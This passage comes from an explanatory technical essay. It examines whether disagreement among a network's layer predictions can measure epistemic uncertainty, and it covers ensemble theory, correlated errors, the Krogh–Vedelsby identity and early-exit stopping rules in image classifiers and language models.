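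In Pythia-410M, the updates of neighbouring layers were also only weakly correlated, as one would expect if they were separate estimates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Even if they are right that the network contains an ensemble, its members are the updates that layers add to the residual stream, while a layer prediction comes from the running total of those updates.

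### Why layer predictions are not paths

A small example shows how paths relate to layers. The state is a single number that starts at 1. The three blocks multiply their input by 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 respectively, and each adds the result to the state. The table lists what every path contributes to the state after each block.

| Blocks on the path | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
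| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 and 2 | | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | | | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | | | 0.15 |
| 2 and 3 | | | −0.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | | | −0.06 |
| **State (sum)** | **1.50** | **0.90** | **1.17** |

Each row of this table is a path, and each layer prediction comes from the sum of a column. Each column contains everything in the column before it, so successive predictions come from nested sums. Block 3 added the difference between 0.90 and 1.17, so these are not conflicting estimates that the network formed separately. This fits the description of layers as a series from weak to strong better than it fits an ensemble of equals.

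The removal experiments also suggest that early logit lens readings may be poor. The logit lens skips all later layers, so a reading after block 34 of 54 leaves out twenty blocks, and removing that many severely reduced the image classifier's performance. The comparison is only approximate, because Veit and colleagues removed random blocks rather than the last ones. But a network's ability to work without one or two blocks does not show that its early layer predictions are good enough to be useful members of an ensemble.

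The table can give each path its own contribution because its blocks only multiply. Real blocks are nonlinear, so their response to a sum is not the sum of their responses. Suppose that block 2 squares its input instead. After block 1 the state is 1 + 0.5, and block 2 outputs 1.5² = 2.25. If block 2 processed the two incoming paths separately, the outputs would be 1² and 0.5², which add up to 1.25. The other 1.00 appears only when block 2 receives the paths together. A path through a nonlinear network is therefore a route for information rather than a separate model with its own output.

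Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give the ensemble view a more exact form. They multiply each block's output by a factor λ and expand the final state in powers of λ:

yₙ = y₀ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(y₀) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ f′ⱼ(y₀) fᵢ(y₀) + terms with λ³ and higher powers

The first sum looks like an ensemble of n one-block models that all take the same starting state as input. The second sum covers pairs of blocks, and it multiplies the output of block i by the derivative f′ⱼ instead of feeding that output into block j. The derivative measures how strongly block j responds to a small change in its input. For the squaring block, with λ = 1, this term is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the amount that was missing above, whereas feeding 0.5 into the block would give 0.25.

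Dherin and Munn conclude that adding depth is mathematically equivalent to enlarging an ensemble, but they note that the analogy is not exact because the paths share weights. The first few terms describe the network well only if λ is small enough. Transformers normally use λ = 1, so the higher terms, which Dherin and Munn find hard to interpret, may be large.

Their own experiments suggest that the higher terms can be useful. Setting λ = 1/n, which turns the first sum into an average, let them train 100-layer networks without normalization (the usual rescaling of values inside the network). These networks reached 87.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 89.0 percent with λ = 1/√n, which gives more weight to interactions between blocks.

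### Sub-networks within the width

The argument about width starts with real ensembles. Suppose that someone trains many networks, divides them into groups and averages the predictions within each group. As the groups grow, every average approaches the same value, the expected prediction of a randomly chosen trained network. The groups then agree with each other, even if the networks within them don't. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. If one measures disagreement as mutual information, it divides exactly:

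disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

For example, suppose two networks assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to two answers, and two other networks assign 10% and 90%. If each of two groups contains one network of each kind, both groups' averaged predictions are 50/50. The disagreement between the groups is then zero, although the disagreement within each group is 0.53 bits.

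Kirsch tested this on 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. (The text calls them Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks, but a caption calls them ResNet-50.) The groupings ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers shrank, and it became somewhat worse at separating these photographs from familiar images.

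Some of the decline comes from the design, because larger groups meant fewer groups, and a small number of predictors shows less disagreement on average. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* corrects for this with a factor of S/(S − 1) for S predictors, which is 1.04 for 24 predictors and 2 for two. Kirsch avoided the problem in a simpler test, which used ten groups of small networks to fit a curve to four data points. Disagreement between the groups still fell as group size rose from 1 to 64.

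Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network may already average over many smaller ones inside it, because each wide layer combines the outputs of many units. Kirsch calls this implicit ensembling. Each member of an ensemble of wide networks would then itself act like an ensemble, so the members should disagree less as they get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and also showed them pictures of clothing. The AUROC in the last column measures how well disagreement separates clothing from digits.

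| Width | Accuracy on digits (%) | Mean disagreement, digits | Mean disagreement, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 98.5 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 98.7 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by about three quarters on digits and by half on clothing, with little change in accuracy. Because the drop was proportionally larger on the familiar digits, the ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits doubled from about 6 to 12, and detection (measured by AUROC) improved slightly. However, Kirsch mentions earlier work in which detection became significantly worse with similar networks on CIFAR-10.

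Disagreement declines more slowly with size in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured disagreement as the reduction in loss from pooling the members' predictions. It fell with model size as a power law with exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20, so models ten times larger disagreed 17 to 37 percent less. The rest of the avoidable error, which pooling does not remove, fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error.

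Wider networks may also agree more with each other without containing an ensemble. Under suitable conditions, theory predicts that infinitely wide networks reach the same solution from different random starts. Kirsch sees a possible connection to implicit ensembling but calls it speculative.

Kirsch looked for ensemble members inside one wide MNIST network by extracting ten smaller networks from it. Kirsch left the weights unchanged and used an optimizer to choose which rows and columns of each weight matrix to keep, aiming for ten networks that each did well on the training data but differed as much as possible from each other. The extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

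This shows that one set of weights can contain competent sub-networks that disagree, but not that the original output was an average of them. The search rewarded differences between the selections, and choosing weights to reduce the training error is a form of training, so the procedure may have created some of the disagreement.

A second experiment uses an average that the network really computes. Many image classifiers calculate features for each region of an image and average them just before the final output. Kirsch removed this averaging step from trained classifiers to get a separate prediction for each region, up to 49 in some networks. He then compared the disagreement among regions with the entropy of the unmodified network, using a measure of how closely accuracy follows the uncertainty score. On ResNet-152, the measure rose from 0.046 to 0.054. On ResNeXt-101 it fell from 0.046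 to 0.043, and on MaxViT, with 256 regions, from 0.043 to 0.037. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising. The regions also cover different parts of the picture, so their predictions may disagree only because the object is in one corner.

Even a deliberate attempt to build an ensemble into one network can fail. BatchEnsemble gives each member its own small modification of a shared weight matrix. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members showed little epistemic uncertainty, and that BatchEnsemble's accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs were close to those of a single network. Shared training also reduces disagreement between language models. According to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, two copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63 percent less than independently trained models.

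Kirsch's proof covers only explicit groups of separately trained networks. The experiments show that wider networks can disagree less and that one network can contain sub-networks that disagree. Kirsch acknowledges that they don't establish that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

### Hidden conflict and layer disagreement

Parts of a network may therefore disagree with each other, but that is no reason to treat the layer predictions as members of an ensemble. If Kirsch's hypothesis is right, layer disagreement could fail to detect this conflict, because a layer prediction uses the whole state and so combines the components across the network's width. Suppose that at every layer, half of the components push the prediction towards Canberra and the other half push it equally strongly towards Sydney. Each layer prediction is then 50/50, so the JSD between layers is zero.

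The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between early and final predictions can be large even if no part of the network favoured a different answer. This can happen when the early layers don't yet have the information they need, so their predictions are near-uniform while the final one is confident.

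## Independence and interchangeability of layer votes

The third premise is that the layers' errors are independent enough for their disagreement to carry information. To see what happens when they are not, suppose M predictors estimate the same number. Each predictor's error has mean zero and variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. If r is 0, one predictor's error gives no hint of another's, and if r is 1, all the predictors make the same error.

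The sum of the M errors has a variance made up of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by M² gives the error of the average:

error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

More predictors shrink only the second term. The shared part, rs², stays the same however many predictors vote.

Disagreement behaves in the opposite way. When one subtracts one prediction from another, the shared part of the error cancels, which leaves a variance of 2s²(1 − r). The usual sample variance is half the average squared difference between pairs, so

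expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same result for panels of AI judges, with an extra factor of (M − 1)/M because it divides by M instead of M − 1.

The average of n independent predictors has an error variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the first formula gives the number of independent predictors that would be as precise as the M correlated ones:

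effective number of votes = M/(1 + (M − 1)r)

For five predictors, the three formulas give these values:

| Correlation r | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 s² | 1.0 s² | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 s² | 0.5 s² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 s² | 0.1 s² | 1.1 |

From the first row to the last, disagreement falls by nine tenths while the error more than quadruples. Anyone who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would put the most trust in the least accurate average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) similarly warns that deep ensembles used in place of engineering simulations can show little uncertainty even when their members are all wrong,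 if those members are highly correlated.

Disagreement can still be useful despite the correlation between layers. If r is 0.9 on every question and only s² varies, disagreement and error rise and fall together. The disagreement is small, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The ranking can fail when r varies between questions. If the first and last rows of the table describe two questions with the same s², disagreement puts them in the wrong order. r could easily be higher on questions where every layer lacks the same fact.

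Even models from different companies can make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Over 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

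### A toy model of layer votes

The layers of one network share more than Kohli's nine models do, because each layer's prediction comes from a running total that includes the previous layer's total. A toy model shows how much correlation this causes by itself. In it, each layer's vote is a single number, such as the score of a particular answer, and each layer changes that number by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance v.

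Vote i is the sum of the first i updates, so its variance is iv. A later vote j contains all of vote i plus some further updates. Their covariance is therefore also iv, and

correlation of votes i and j = iv/√(iv × jv) = √(i/j)

In the toy model with 32 layers, the correlation is 0.98 between the last two votes, 0.50 between votes 8 and 32, and 0.18 between votes 1 and 32. The average over all pairs is about 2/3. Once all votes are on the same scale, the formula gives 32/(1 + 31 × 0.67), or about 1.5 effective votes. Kohli also uses a check that does not assume equal correlations, dividing the number of votes by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which gives about 1.4. Extra depth barely helps, since by the main formula 8 layers give 1.4 effective votes and an unlimited number would give 1.5.

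Errors grow with depth in this model, whereas real layers usually improve the prediction. We can reverse this by defining a layer's error as the sum of the updates still to come, so that the last layer has no error. The 32 states before it, including the starting state, have the same set of correlations in reverse order, so they are again worth about 1.5 votes.

Real transformers break the model's assumptions in both directions:

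| Assumption | Departures that leave fewer votes | Departures that leave more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Updates are independent | Later layers reinforce earlier ones | Later layers cancel earlier ones |
| Updates are equally large | The starting state or early updates dominate | Updates grow with depth |
| Errors average zero | All layers lack the same fact | |
| The readings add no error | A tuned lens pulls each reading towards the final output | A logit lens misreads each layer in a different way |

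The limit can depend heavily on the size of the updates. If the variance of the running total grew with the square of depth, the average correlation would fall to 1/2 and the limit would rise to 2 votes. Layers also differ in what they do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites a study that found four phases of inference. In the third, layers gather evidence for candidate tokens, and in the fourth, they suppress irrelevant features. Suppression cancels part of what earlier layers added, so it should lower the correlation between early and late votes.

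Misreadings by the logit lens raise the effective number of votes without adding information. If the lens misreads layers 5 and 6 in unrelated ways, their votes look more independent only because each is less accurate. The figure of 1.5 is therefore not an estimate for any real transformer, but adding to a running total is enough to reduce 32 votes to fewer than two effective ones.

### Other sources of dependence

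Layers would be dependent even without the running total, because they are trained together, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are trained separately. If an unlucky initialization leads a network to learn a mistaken rule, many of its layers may rely on that rule.

*Network Fission Ensembles for Low-Cost Self-Ensembles* (2024) compares how often classifiers disagree with and without shared weights. Two classifiers that shared their early layers and then branched gave different answers on 10.2 percent of test images, while two separately trained networks differed on 15.3 percent. All four classifiers had almost the same accuracy.

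Shared weights are less of a problem in some wide networks. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared one network with twenty outputs to an ensemble of twenty networks. With 10 units per hidden layer, the outputs were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates, but with 100 units the estimates came close to the ensemble's. This result may not carry over to layer votes, because the twenty outputs all used the same final state, whereas layer votes use successive ones.

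Information lost early is another source of dependence. If an early layer represents two people's names identically, and later layers can't recover the difference from other tokens, none of the later votes can distinguish the names. A shared output matrix can also make votes dependent. The logit lens uses the same matrix W at every layer, so if W gives one token too high a score, it may do so throughout the network. Exit heads avoid this problem because they have their own output weights.

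Engineers usually train all exit heads together on the same labels. According to *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the usual training loss rewards each head for the information it provides alone about the correct label, but does nothing to reduce how much the heads repeat each other. Both factors determine how much information the heads provide jointly.

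Training the heads to imitate a common teacher makes them more alike. In *Network Fission Ensembles for Low-Cost Self-Ensembles*, two exits with partly separate weights differed on 15.4 percent of images, about as often as separately trained networks do. When the researchers also trained each exit to match the exits' average, disagreement fell to 10.4 percent, but the combined prediction's accuracy rose from 82.6 to 83.5 percent because each exit had improved. Engineers who mainly want accuracy therefore have good reason to accept less disagreement, though some designs deliberately make the heads share less.

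### Why layers are not samples of models

Whether separately trained networks make independent errors depends on what varies. If the question stays fixed and researchers retrain the networks many times, the covariance between the networks is zero, as *MotherNets* (2018) points out, because nothing random in one training run affects another. But when the networks stay fixed, their errors are correlated across questions, because some questions are hard for all of them.

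Both fit into one equation. The error of member i on question x is

eᵢ(x) = b(x) + dᵢ(x)

where b is the average error of all networks that such training could produce, and dᵢ is peculiar to one training run. Across questions, the correlation between two members is the share of the error variance that comes from b. If that share is 40 percent, even an unlimited number of members is worth only 1/0.4 = 2.5 votes. Adding members averages out the d terms but leaves b unchanged. The members can disagree only through their d terms, which show how differently training could have turned out.

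When the weights are fixed, the layers have no such random part. Running the same question again gives the same layer predictions, apart from tiny rounding differences, so their errors can be correlated only in the second sense. The formulas for correlated votes still apply as averages over many questions, but the layers are not samples of possible models.

Kirsch describes an ensemble's mutual information as a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples) because the members are draws from the distribution of trained models. Applied to layers, the same formula instead measures how much knowing the layer number reduces uncertainty about the prediction, and it does not involve the posterior over weights.

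The way a network reaches its answers may depend little on its random initialization. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) trained 25 image classifiers per architecture from different random initializations and found that their prediction depth was closely repeatable between networks of the same architecture. The members of a deep ensemble, by contrast, disagree only because their training runs differ.

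Layer disagreement and ensemble disagreement may still be high on the same questions. For example, answers about a topic that is rare in the training data might take more layers to settle and also depend more on the model's random initialization. But researchers would have to test this link for each kind of model and question.

### Interchangeable members

The members of a deep ensemble are interchangeable because, before testing, there is no reason to expect member 4 to be better than member 2. Statisticians call such predictors exchangeable. A formula for the ensemble's disagreement can therefore ignore the order of its members without losing information.

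Layers have a fixed order, and later ones are usually better. Suppose three layers, in order, give the correct one of two answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.86 bits and the average of their entropies is 0.72 bits, so their "mutual information" is the difference, 0.14 bits. That is more than the 0.12 bits for two networks that favour opposite answers at 70/30 and 30/70, even though the three layers never favour the wrong answer and only become more confident in the right one.

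The same probabilities in reverse order describe a network that starts at 0.95 and ends undecided. The score is again 0.14 bits, although the second network deserves much less trust. Any measure that treats the layers as an unordered set, including the variance of one answer's probability, gives both networks the same score.

An experiment on medical images suggests the problem is real. In *Layer Ensembles*, Kushibar, Campello and colleagues (2022) attached ten output heads to different layers of one network (not a transformer) that outlines breast masses in mammograms and structures in heart scans. They argue that the heads' random starting weights are enough to make their errors partly independent, and that the method can be considered equivalent to a deep ensemble. The table gives rank correlations between several scores and outline quality, measured by overlap with experts' outlines.

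| Score | Breast masses | Heart structures |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across five separate networks | −0.785 | −0.377 |
| Variance across layers | 0.620 | 0.203 |
| Agreement between neighbouring layers | 0.785 | 0.649 |

An uncertainty score should correlate negatively with quality. The correlation was negative across the five networks but positive across layers, which means that the layers varied more on images the network outlined well. Mutual information across the layers also correlated positively with quality (0.597 and 0.207). This may be because on easy images the late layers produce a confident outline while the early ones are still vague.

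The score in the last row uses the order of the layers. It compares each head's outline with the next one's and adds up the agreement over the sequence. As expected, good outlines had high agreement. On breast masses this score correlated with outline quality as strongly as the deep ensemble's score did, and on heart structures it correlated more strongly. The layers evidently contained useful information about errors, but the formula borrowed from ensembles gave a correlation in the wrong direction.

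### The Krogh–Vedelsby identity

Some researchers justify layer disagreement with a result from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. For predictions f₁ to f_M with the average f̄, and a correct value y, it says

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term is the members' disagreement. Abe and colleagues' equation for the Brier score is a version of this identity.

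The proof is to write each member's error as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), square it, and average over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof for weighted averages as well. The result holds for every input and does not require the members to be independent, so it applies to the layers of one network and even to identical copies of one predictor. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), later work extended it from squared error to other losses, including the logarithmic score.

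But for a given average member error, the identity implies that more disagreement means less ensemble error, so it does not show that disagreement signals error. Suppose the correct temperature is 20 degrees. If two predictors both give 23, their average squared error is 9, their disagreement is 0, and the ensemble's squared error is 9. If one gives 23 and the other 17, the average squared error is still 9, but the disagreement is also 9 and the ensemble's prediction of 20 is exactly right.

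Higher disagreement can therefore indicate higher ensemble error only if the members' own errors tend to rise by more than the disagreement does. That may well happen, but the identity doesn't guarantee it. Models can also agree and still have high errors, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes. The paper uses the identity to work out when separately trained models will agree.

Krogh and Vedelsby estimated an ensemble's error by combining disagreement with cross-validation, which tests models on labelled examples held out from training. They defined disagreement as an average over unlabelled data, so measuring it requires no correct answers. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the identity is equivalent to the standard split of error into bias and variance when the randomness comes from choosing a model from a fixed list. For layers, this "variance"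 is the variation among the layers of one network, not among other networks that the same data could have produced.

### Forward-Forward Regression

In *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, Liu and colleagues cite the Krogh–Vedelsby identity in support of a layer-based score for epistemic uncertainty. Their design removes one source of dependence between layers, because no error signal passes back from later layers to earlier ones. For most tasks, the network has three hidden layers, which divide the range of possible values into 16, 32 and 64 bins. Each layer assigns a probability to each of its bins, and its prediction is the average of the bins' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. A final output combines information from all the layers to give a fourth prediction. The uncertainty score is the variance of the four predictions.

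The researchers tested the score on four artificial tasks. In the table, the first column of numbers, calculated from the published figures, is the average squared error of the four predictions divided by the squared error of their average. The other columns give the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the size of the error. Monte Carlo dropout used ten runs, and the snapshot ensemble used five versions of one network saved during training.

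| Task | Member error ÷ ensemble error | Layer variance | Monte Carlo dropout | Snapshot ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 target, 2 inputs | 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1 target, 5 inputs | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 targets, 7 inputs | 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 4 targets, 7 inputs | 2.8 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

If the four predictors were unbiased and equally accurate, the first column would be their effective number of votes, and 1.8 to 3.2 out of four would be a good result. The layers probably aren't equally accurate, since they work with different bins, and one poor predictor can inflate the ratio. For example, if one predictor is off by 4 and the other three are exactly right, the ratio is 4 even though the average is less accurate than three of the four predictors.

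Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that the layers complement each other. When they removed the averaging and used only the final output on five real datasets, the error rose on all five. On a task of estimating machine-tool wear, for instance, the typical error rose from 13.5 to 15.0.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network of the same design with backpropagation, the usual method, in which error signals pass through all layers, and gave each layer an additional objective. Averaging this network's layer predictions reduced the error on the two tasks with one target but increased it on the other two, from 0.012 to 0.019 and from 0.019 to 0.039. This result is more relevant to transformers than the success of the local method, because transformers are normally trained with backpropagation and without a separate objective for each layer.

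The layer variance tracked errors better than both alternatives on all four tasks, although the margin on the second was small. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a deep ensemble. The two alternatives also came from a network trained with backpropagation, so they were tested on a different network's errors than the layer variance was.

The targets in these tasks are exact functions of the inputs, with no noise, so the experiment can't show whether the score would stay low when the outcome is random, as the fourth test requires. The experiment supports using layer variance to detect errors in this type of network, but calling it "epistemic uncertainty" still depends on the analogy with ensembles.

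### Measuring the dependence

A direct test would be to train several copies of a model from different seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data, then give every copy the same questions and record which ones each layer gets wrong. Researchers could then compare the error correlation between two layers of the same copy with the correlation between the same two layers in different copies. If the errors of layers 20 and 24 had a correlation of 0.8 within a copy and 0.5 across copies, the 0.5 would reflect questions that are hard for any such network, and the additional 0.3 would come from the two layers being in the same network.

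Differences in accuracy can make layers look more independent than they are. Suppose the last layer gets a tenth of the questions wrong, and an early layer gets half wrong, including all of those the last layer misses. The correlation between their errors is only 0.33, even though that is the highest value possible with those error rates. A fair comparison between layers and seeds therefore needs predictors of similar accuracy, or a measure that accounts for the difference.

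Independence between seeds also needs measuring. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two versions of one model that differed only in the seed of their final training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This final training changed only a small set of added weights, so the correlation could be lower for models trained separately from the start. But separate training doesn't guarantee independence. The graph networks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* kept agreeing even on shifted data, where their errors grew.

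The effective number of votes also doesn't measure their quality. In the judge study, a panel of three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4 votes, and its majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding three more leading models and five weaker ones raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5 percent.

The closest published comparison of layers and seeds uses a different measure. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance between language models from the probabilities they assign to 10,000 texts. Copies of Pythia 410M trained from seven seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. The paper also uses the logit lens to treat each layer of 50 popular models as a separate model. The median distance between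 neighbouring layers was 3.0 bits per byte, about thirty times the distance between seeds and more than the 2.2 between randomly chosen models of all types.

These distances do not show that layers are more independent than separately trained networks. Kishino and colleagues warn that the readings from shallow layers contain substantial noise, and the seed and layer distances come from different sets of models. A greater distance also does not always mean a lower correlation, as *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) explains. Two untrained models are close together because both assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, but their small deviations are random, so their correlation is near zero. Two simple models that use the same word frequencies but differ in how sharply they favour common words can be far apart, with a correlation near one.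 Similarly, if layer 20 always gave a blurred version of layer 21's prediction, the two could differ on every question without layer 20 adding an independent vote.

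## Early exits: agreement as a stopping rule and disagreement as a warning

If the layers of a network already agree on an answer, running the remaining ones may waste computation. Early exit builds on this idea. Engineers attach exit heads to several intermediate layers, and the network handles each input in three steps:

1. It runs as far as the next exit head, which gives a layer prediction.
2. A stopping rule checks this prediction, and in some designs the earlier ones as well.
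3. If the prediction passes, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next head.

Most studies of early exit report speed and accuracy, so they provide evidence mainly on the first of the four tests, whether a score ranks errors above correct answers. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs or the effect of more training data.

### Confidence thresholds and patience

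The simplest rule stops at the first head whose top probability exceeds a threshold. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) used this rule for image classifiers. If no head reached the threshold, the system returned the most confident prediction from any of the heads.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, proposed a patience rule. A counter goes up by one when a head gives the same top answer as the head before it, and returns to zero when the answer changes. The network stops when the counter reaches a chosen number t, meaning t + 1 heads in a row have agreed.

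In the Canberra example, the five layers' top answers were Sydney, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra and Canberra. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would stop at layer 3, where Sydney has a probability of 0.55. A patience of 1 would give the correct answer, but only at layer 5, so it would save no computation.

The threshold rule looks at one head at a time and assumes that its confidence is reliable. The patience rule ignores confidence and assumes that each further agreement is new evidence. Zhou and colleagues prove, for questions with two possible answers, that patience improves accuracy if

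n − t < (1/2q)ᵗ · (p/q) − p

where n is the number of heads, q the error rate of each intermediate head and p the error rate of the final one. With 12 heads, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of 4 is enough.

The proof assumes that the chance of t + 1 particular heads all being wrong is qᵗ⁺¹, which is correct only if their errors are independent. For five heads with q = 0.2, this gives 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If the heads always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 20 percent.

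In a simulation with independent heads of equal accuracy, the best patience was about 3, but on real tasks a 12-layer ALBERT model did best with 6 or 7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to real heads becoming more accurate with depth. Correlated errors may also contribute, because they make each further agreement weaker evidence.

Patience still worked well on ALBERT. With t = 6, the model ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 80.4 to 80.9 on the test data. On BERT, the same rule reduced MNLI accuracy from 84.5 to 83.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that exit heads work less well on BERT's intermediate layers because its original training never connected those layers to an output.

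Small changes of wording designed to mislead ALBERT cut its accuracy on one task to 5.5 percent without early exits, 9.2 percent with a confidence threshold and 19.3 percent with patience. An attack on the patience rule has to mislead several heads in a row, so this result suggests that the heads don't share all their weaknesses.

### Stopping rules in current language models

Early exit is harder during text generation because each layer uses the stored states of earlier tokens to process a new token. A token that exits at layer 14 leaves no states for the layers above. *River-LLM* (2026) calls this gap a critical bottleneck for letting each token exit at its own layer.

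In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) filled the gap with estimates computed from the exit layer's state. He used a tuned lens and a confidence threshold at the middle layer of three language models. He counted an early token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together made up 90 percent of the full model's probability.

On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B had an acceptance rate of 87.4 percent, the highest of seven kinds of text. But with a threshold of 0.7, the method solved only 12 of 60 problems, while the full model solved all 60. Kaplan explains that a response has roughly 200 tokens, of which perhaps five determine whether the answer is right. Measuring agreement with the final layer therefore can't replace checking the answers, and an uncertainty score validated only against the full model's output could fail in the same way.

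The confidence threshold required at a middle layer also depended on the kind of text. For 90 percent of early tokens to be acceptable, Qwen2.5-1.5B needed a threshold of 0.30 on arithmetic and 0.98 on explanations in Chinese. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes methods that choose thresholds with statistical guarantees. One of them limits the loss of performance relative to the full model, provided the calibration data resemble the inputs in use. It leaves changes in the inputs to future work.

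Kaplan also tried a signal that needs less compute, the similarity between the states of neighbouring layers. In a smaller model, its rank correlation with acceptance was between −0.12 and 0.11, so it was hardly better than chance. Confidence separated acceptable from unacceptable tokens with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85.

Newer models may offer fewer chances to exit early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an idealized rule that is given in advance how similar each layer's output is to the final one. Accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule could skip 4.7 percent of the layers in Llama 2 7B, but only 0.2 percent in Llama 3 8B and 0.1 percent in Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception at 7.3 percent.

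Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers, but they read the intermediate layers with the logit lens. When Kaplan did the same halfway through a small Qwen model, at most 1.4 percent of tokens were acceptable, compared with 61 to 78 percent after a learned correction. Some of the apparent disagreement between layers could therefore come from the lens.

Wei and colleagues also followed Pythia-12B through training and found that the middle layers became less similar to its final layer. Epistemic uncertainty should generally fall as a model sees more data, so the overall level of layer disagreement can't measure it directly. Disagreement on a particular topic might still fall when the model trains on that topic.

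A high exit rate doesn't always mean that a model did much less computation. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) uses small trained networks to decide where each token exits. In one test with a 32-layer model, all 322 prompt tokens were counted as exiting, but 306 of them did so only at layer 31. The system still ran every layer to keep the stored states complete.

Agreement rules are more common in looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) stops when the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive loops falls below 0.0005. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) found that stopping each token separately gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than a fixed number of loops with the same average depth. One of its two models used the distance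 between successive states to decide when to stop, and the other used a learned rule. *Commit Locally, Exit Globally* (2026) applies patience to diffusion language models, which fill in text over many steps. It requires a longer run of agreement if the answer has already changed several times.

These rules detect that a computation has settled, but it can settle on a wrong answer. The looped model from 2025 needed 3.5 more steps on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The number of steps alone doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or the questions were ambiguous.

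### Correct answers that later layers overturn

Kaya and colleagues studied how a prediction changes as it passes through a network. Their main example was VGG-16, an image classifier without residual connections, applied to Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They attached six exit heads, after about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the computation. They trained only the heads, so the network's final answers stayed the same.

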